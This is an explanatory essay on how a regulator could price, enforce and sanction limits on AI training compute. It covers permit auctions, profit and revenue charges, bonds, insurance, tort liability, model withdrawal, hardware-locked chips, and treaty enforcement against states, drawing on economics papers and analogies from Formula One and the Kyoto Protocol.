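Montero's auction is meant to deal with both market power and collusion. Each firm bids for permits, and the regulator issues them until the harm from one more equals its value according to the bids. The regulator then returns part of each firm's payment, so that the firm pays exactly for the harm it does to everyone else, including the other bidders. This makes honest bidding each firm's best strategy, whatever the others do. With three identical developers in the example above, the regulator would sell seven permits at $7 billion each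 and return 10 percent of the $49 billion. With 100 firms, the refund would be less than 0.3 percent, because no single firm could move the price much.

If the three developers colluded, their most profitable plan would be to submit one honest joint bid. They would get a larger refund but still use seven units. Montero admits that less profitable forms of collusion could distort the result, but he sees no reason for firms to choose them if they can enforce the best one.

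Even this auction requires the regulator to know how much harm each unit does, and it can reveal only what developers themselves know. Weitzman accepts that managers and engineers often cannot say in advance what production will cost, and assumes that firms find the best level by trial and error. A developer that stakes its future on a single run cannot do that.

### Taking a share afterward

The government could avoid forecasting a run's value by taking a share of its eventual profit. At 25 percent, the developer would pay $250 million on a profit of $1 billion and $8.25 billion on a profit of $33 billion.

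A charge set as a share of profit does not make a profitable run unprofitable. If the government takes 90 percent, the developer still keeps 10 percent, which is more than it would get by stopping. A charge set as a share of revenue can stop a run, but only one with a low profit margin. If the government takes 25 percent of revenue, a run that costs 80 cents per dollar of revenue will lose money, while one that costs 10 cents will go ahead. A revenue charge is therefore a poor way to protect a cap.

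Profit is also hard to measure. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, mainly because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss was only $693 million. A charge based on net profit would have raised nothing, even though investors thought Anthropic was worth far more than before.

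Revenue is harder to manipulate, but the regulator would have to decide how much of it came from the excess compute. A simple rule might charge a company 0.1 percent of its total revenue for two years for each missing permit. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. With annual revenue at that level, being ten permits short would cost it about $460 million a year. A year earlier it would have cost about $32 million, so the charge would have grown almost 15-fold without any change to the rule. A startup that had no revenue and used its model only for research would pay nothing.

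The payment would also come too late if the model caused a disaster before it earned any money. The regulator could reduce this problem by charging a fixed sum before the run, based on expected harm, and taking a share of revenue later. The fixed sum would be the deterrent, and the share would give the public part of any unexpected gain.

### When to change the charge

If a regulator starts with a bad estimate, watching who pays may not correct it, because each decision shows only whether the run was worth more or less than the charge. Suppose the charge is $3.1 billion and developers plan ten runs in a year. If the log standard deviation of the runs' values is 1.5, two or three developers will pay on average. If it is 2, about three will. The regulator couldn't tell these cases apart from a year of payments, although the charge needed to stop all but 1 percent of runs is three times as high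 in the second case.

Weitzman also warns against thinking of regulation as constant fine-tuning. Firms won't take a rule seriously if they expect it to change soon, and they can't easily undo investments they made under the old one. Fixed review dates, such as every January, let developers plan. The evidence considered at each review should depend on the charge's aim. If the charge is meant to reflect harm, higher profits are a reason to raise it only if they suggest that models have become more dangerous. If it is meant to protect the cap, higher profits are a reason to raise it even when the estimate of harm stays the same.

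An automatic trigger would respond faster than a yearly review. For example, the charge might rise by half whenever developers paid for more than five excess units in a quarter. But developers would then rush to pay for the first five units before the charge rose. Kennedy and colleagues object similarly to adjusting a tax in response to firms' behavior, because firms can act to influence the next rate. A trigger based on outside evidence, such as the results of independent safety tests on many companies' models, would be harder to manipulate.

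Developers have a reason to hurry whenever they expect the charge to rise. If the charge for Cedar's excess is due to double from $3 billion to $6 billion on January 1, Cedar would gain by spending up to $3 billion to finish in December. It might rent extra chips at high prices or skip safety checks during training. Raising the charge by about 6 percent each month would also double it in a year, but finishing a month early would then save Cedar only about $180 million at first, rising to about $340 million by the end of the year.

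The law would also have to say which date determines the rate. If it were the date a run started, developers could start small runs just before a rise and expand them later. Charging for each unit of compute at the rate on the day the developer used it would prevent that. Developers would then risk an increase in the middle of a run, so the regulator could publish ordinary increases a year ahead and reserve sudden ones for new evidence of serious danger.

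## What can be done when no payment would deter?

A charge or fine could not always deter a run, even if the regulator knew exactly what the run was worth. The developer might not have the money to pay, or might expect to gain more than any court would take. If the developer were a state, no court could make it pay.

### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such people take up dangerous activities too readily and take too little care once they have started, because someone with $30,000 treats a possible bill for $100,000 exactly like a bill for $30,000.

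Suppose Cedar has $10 billion in assets and would gain $20 billion from its run. The finished model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the run should not go ahead. But Cedar could never pay more than $30 billion, so a law that made it liable for the whole disaster would cost it only $0.3 billion on average.

Suppose a safety measure costing $0.2 billion would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save Cedar only $0.15 billion in expected payments, so Cedar would not buy it. Shavell found that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. If the law counted the measure as proper care, buying it would free Cedar from the whole $0.3 billion in expected payments, so Cedar would buy it. A developer with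 little to lose may therefore respond better to a specific safety rule than to the threat of having to pay for harm. The run would still go ahead, with the remaining $25 billion of expected harm.

Fines have the same limit. A fine can take at most $30 billion from Cedar, or $7.5 billion on average if inspectors find a quarter of hidden runs, and setting it higher would not deter Cedar any more. Cedar would need $60 billion of other assets before any fine could outweigh a $20 billion gain.

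One remedy is to make other companies liable too, if they have money of their own and some control over the offender. For compute, the obvious candidate is the cloud company that rents out the chips. Making parent companies liable would also stop a developer from putting its riskiest run in a subsidiary with no assets.

### Taxing harm before or after it happens

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask whether a tax could solve the problem. In their model, a developer can test a new AI system on a limited number of people before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The system may harm people who don't use it, and nobody knows how much.

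Suppose a full release would earn the developer $20 billion, which is also what the system is worth to its users. There is a 10 percent chance that the system does $300 billion of harm, and otherwise it does none. The expected harm is $30 billion, which is more than the system is worth, so the developer should not release it.

A tax on actual harm fails here because the developer can pay no more than its revenue of $20 billion. It expects to pay that one time in ten, or $2 billion on average, so it releases the system. A tax charged in advance works better. The regulator charges the expected harm of $30 billion and can collect only $20 billion, but it collects that sum whether or not anything goes wrong, so the developer gains nothing from a release.

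The advance tax does not work as well for trials. A trial on 1 percent of the users would earn $0.2 billion and cause $0.3 billion of expected harm. The tax takes the $0.2 billion, and the remaining $0.1 billion of harm falls mostly on the public. A bigger trial adds almost nothing to the developer's costs and is more likely to show whether the system is safe, so the developer tests it on too many people.

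Taxes are also harder to design when the developer and the regulator disagree about the danger. A developer that thinks a disaster is impossible will ignore a tax on actual harm, however much money it has. The regulator could base an advance tax on its own estimate of the danger, but to get the size of the trial right it would also have to correct for the developer's optimism. It can't observe that optimism, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic if this lowered their tax.

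Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the size of the trial directly, then use the results to allow or forbid a full release. In their model, this gives the ideal outcome even if the regulator knows nothing about the developer's beliefs. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of this kind. The best tax at the release stage has the same effect as allowing or forbidding release, since it is zero for an acceptable system and equals the entire price of an unacceptable one.

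Trials make sense only if the system can be withdrawn afterward. If a release is permanent, the model implies that any system whose expected harm exceeds its benefits should be forbidden. The model also assumes that the system already exists, so it doesn't address dangers that arise during training.

### Bonds and insurance

A bond avoids the difficulty of collecting a fine. The developer deposits money with the regulator before training, gets it back once inspectors have checked its records, and loses it if it cheated. But the bond has to be as large as the penalty it replaces, and even an honest developer has to raise the money. Suppose deposits earn 4 percent interest and Cedar's investors expect 10 percent, so each dollar on deposit costs Cedar six cents a year. Suppose also that the chance of detection is again 25 percent.

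| What the bond has to enforce | Size of bond | Yearly cost to an honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| A buy-out charge of $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $0.12 billion |
| A ban on a run worth $20 billion | $80 billion | $4.8 billion |

A bond is a sensible way to back up a moderate charge, but one large enough to back up a ban would cost law-abiding developers nearly ten times as much each year as that charge.

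Compulsory insurance needs less cash up front. If the insurer sets the premium equal to the expected harm, the developer has to weigh all of that harm before starting. However, Shavell warns that insurance can make people more careless if the insurer cannot see what precautions they take. He imagines a nuclear power company worth $200 million that must hold a $1 billion policy. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its staff, the company may spend less on training than it would with its own $200 million at risk. Insurance should exclude fines for deliberately hiding a run, or the fines would stop deterring anyone.

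An insurer can be judgment proof too. If insurers could raise only $100 billion to cover Cedar's possible $5 trillion disaster, a 1 percent chance of that disaster would cost them $1 billion on average. They might charge little more than $1 billion for a risk whose expected harm is $50 billion. A law that required cover for the full $5 trillion would in practice be a ban, because nobody could sell the policy. Guerreiro and colleagues note that some major insurers have already tried to exclude AI from the liabilities they cover for companies.

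In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that no court could collect damages after a true catastrophe, and would punish near misses instead. He imagines an AI system that tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial, harming each of them by $100,000. A court decides that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive an extra $20 million.

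A large company could pay that bill. But the extra damages are 200 times the actual harm, and Weil concedes that courts are reluctant to award such high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness. The method also fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller accident first. Weil would combine it with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital itself, would not be allowed to release the model.

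He rejects the American approach to nuclear power, in which the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes operators buy insurance but caps their liability. A cap helps guarantee compensation up to a certain amount, but it gives the operator no financial reason to prevent damage above that amount.

### Taking away the model or the next one

A developer that can pay may still expect to gain more from a violation than any court would take. The government can then threaten a penalty other than a payment. Suppose Cedar spends $5 billion on a hidden run and expects to earn $25 billion from the model, for the same $20 billion gain as before. Inspectors have a 25 percent chance of finding the run before the model earns anything. If they do, they could shut the model down, bar Cedar from three later runs worth $58.5 billion in total, or both.

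| What happens if inspectors find the run | Cedar's average gain from hiding it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 billion |
| Cedar loses the model | $13.75 billion |
| Cedar loses its later runs | $5.4 billion |
| Cedar loses both | −$0.9 billion |

When the regulator shuts down a model, the developer loses whatever the model is worth, so the regulator doesn't need to estimate its value. But Cedar would still escape detection three times out of four. If losing the model were the only punishment, inspectors would have to find more than 80 percent of hidden runs to deter Cedar. Adding the loss of future runs makes hiding unprofitable on average, but only barely.

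Some sanctions of this kind are already law, while others exist only on paper.

| Sanction | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of future permits | Law in some carbon markets and fisheries, proposed for compute | Little threat to a developer that needs only one run |
| Court order to stop | Available under many existing laws | Has to come before the damage is done |
| Withdrawal of a model from the market | Law in the EU, proposed in the United States | The developer may go on using the model itself |
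| Ban on exporting | Law in the United States | Affects only companies that export |
| Refusal of cloud computing | Cloud companies can already do it | Does not reach chips the developer owns |
| Chips that need a renewable license | Technical design | Years from widespread use |

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Act itself punishes refusal with a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, so a company willing to pay might ignore the order too. American judges have a stronger threat because they can jail people who defy a court order.

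Anthropic has drafted a US federal bill that would let the government block a model's release or use. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control. Under these terms, the government could not block a model merely because its developer trained it with too much compute.

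Some measures don't need a new law. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware, and rates denying customers cloud computing as ready for use because cloud companies already suspend customers who break their rules. But a suspended customer might move to a provider in another country.

### A cut in testing time

Formula One motor racing provides a small real example of a sanction in kind. The sport caps each team's annual spending, and Red Bull exceeded the 2021 cap of about £118 million by £1.86 million, or 1.6 percent. According to *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022), a settlement published by the FIA, the sport's governing body, the overspend would have been only 0.37 percent if Red Bull had claimed a tax credit correctly.

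Red Bull agreed to pay $7 million, a little over three times the overspend. *Red Bull hit with $7m fine, docked car development time* (Medland, 2022) reports that the fine did not count toward the team's later spending caps. Paying it therefore left the team with just as much to spend on its cars.

The other part of the settlement affected the cars directly by cutting Red Bull's allowance for aerodynamic testing by 10 percent for 12 months. A team normally entitled to 70 percent of the standard amount would get 63 percent. The allowance covers computer simulations of airflow as well as time in a wind tunnel, so this was partly a cut in compute.

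A compute regulator could do the same by cutting Cedar's yearly allocation from 30 permits to 27, as long as it also stopped Cedar from buying replacements. For a company in a close race, the cut could matter more than a fine its investors can easily cover. But a modest cut may not change who wins. Red Bull still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. It also kept its results from the season in which it overspent, and it avoided the risk of a harsher punishment by settling, according to BreakingNews.ie (2022).

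### Chips that need a license

Regulators might not need to threaten developers if the chips enforced the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. The second processor could block large computations unless the owner held a current license, and could stop the chip if the owner failed to install a software update every three months or so. If someone opened the case, the device could destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

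Ansari describes two related designs. In one, a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed when its license expires, so a four-month training run would take more than 33 years. In the other, the chip holds an allowance that counts down as it computes.

This kind of allowance would work well with a buy-out charge. The regulator could load Cedar's 40 permits onto its chips and add another ten when Cedar paid. Because Cedar would pay before computing, it could not go bankrupt owing the charge, and it could not secretly exceed its permits unless it broke the lock or had other chips.

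No chip with such a lock is on sale. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would take another four years to spread. Chips sold before then would have no lock. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

There is also a political objection, since whoever can switch off a country's chips has power over that country. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could control the rules jointly, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

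### When the offender is a state

The Kyoto Protocol shows how hard it is to punish a government. Richer countries accepted limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012. For each metric ton a country emitted over its limit, the rules cut its limit for the next period by 1.3 tons. The country also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and lost the right to sell permits to other countries.

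The extra 30 percent works like interest on a loan, at about 5.4 percent a year over five years. If we ignore other interest, a country could gain by exceeding its limit only if it expected the cost of cutting a ton to fall by more than 23 percent before the debt came due.

That calculation assumes the country pays its debt. The deduction had no effect unless the country accepted a limit for the next period, and the country could ask for a looser limit to offset what it owed. It could also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

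Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's deduction for missing its emissions target by withdrawing from the treaty. It had promised to bring its emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they had risen far above it. In December 2011 the government announced the withdrawal, saying that meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on December 15, 2012, two weeks before the commitment period ended.

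A compute treaty with the same rule would have the same gap. A country that exceeded its limit by ten permits would owe 13 the next year, or nothing if it left, and it would keep the models it had trained. The rule would deter only if leaving were worse for the country than staying. Members could, for example, refuse to sell advanced chips to any country that withdrew. That threat is strong while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all such chips. It would weaken as others learned to make them, and it would do little against a country that made its own.

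Petrie and colleagues intend their locked chips partly for powerful states that can resist punishment. But Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof meters on chips, are the least developed. Physical inspection of data centers is ready now, but it can only reveal a breach, and the other countries would still have to decide how to respond.

### How a low charge crosses borders

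A state can also weaken a compute limit without breaking any agreement because, as Jacoby and Ellerman warned, the lowest buy-out charge spreads through linked permit markets. Suppose Britain and the United States each issue 100 permits, and the buy-out charge per permit is $3 million in Britain and $30 million in the United States. American permits trade at $20 million before the two countries start accepting each other's permits.

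British developers can now sell their permits to American developers and pay the British charge to cover their own compute. The sellers will undercut one another until permits cost $3 million in both countries.

Britain could forbid its developers to export extra permits bought from the government, but they would then export their ordinary permits and pay the charge at home. The American price would stay above $3 million only if American developers wanted more than the 100 permits Britain had issued. If they wanted 50, the British treasury would collect $150 million, and the United States would have 50 more units of training than it had planned.

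Weak enforcement spreads between linked markets in the same way. Suppose Britain also charged $30 million but caught only one hidden unit in ten, and fined the developer $30 million for each one caught. Hiding a unit would cost $3 million on average, and British developers could sell their permits abroad and hide their own use. Countries that link their markets therefore have to agree on inspections too. Alternatively, the United States could require ten British permits in place of one American permit, which would bring the cost of using them back up to $30 million.

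### Would governments carry out the threat?

Severe sanctions are hard to impose because they often hurt people who did nothing wrong. If hospitals and businesses depend on Cedar's model, shutting it down harms them as well as Cedar.

In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) show how the threat of a ban can fail to deter developers. There, the developer also chooses how ambitious a system to build. In theory, the regulator could get the ideal result by threatening to ban anything too ambitious. But once the developer has built such a system and tests suggest it is safe, banning it would waste a useful system. The regulator then has a strong reason to relent, and developers who foresee this take more risk than they should.

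Cedar could reason the same way about a model it trained without permits. A lighter sanction that the regulator was sure to apply might therefore deter more than a ban that few people expected it to enforce. The regulator could, for instance, let customers keep using the model but take Cedar's profits from it and cut Cedar's permits for the following year. The legislature could make this sanction believable by writing it into law and giving officials no power to waive it.

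Another objection is that strict financial requirements protect big companies from competition. Few developers could deposit $80 billion, or even $2 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude people who have few assets but ought to be allowed in. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay $100,000 for the risk. They could more easily meet a requirement to buy insurance, because the premium depends on the expected damage rather than the worst case, but only if an insurer is willing to sell it.

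Large companies may also influence the rules, which Guerreiro and colleagues list among the main dangers of regulating AI. But they also describe a model by Callander and Li in which regulators get more reliable information from established firms than from newcomers. Established firms profit from the existing technology, so they want only innovations that improve on it. Newcomers have no such stake and press for approval whenever it suits them.

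Taking away future permits has the opposite bias to a bond. It threatens an established developer that plans many more runs, but does little to deter a newcomer that has staked everything on one. The regulator could demand bonds only from newcomers, but that would make it even harder for them to compete.
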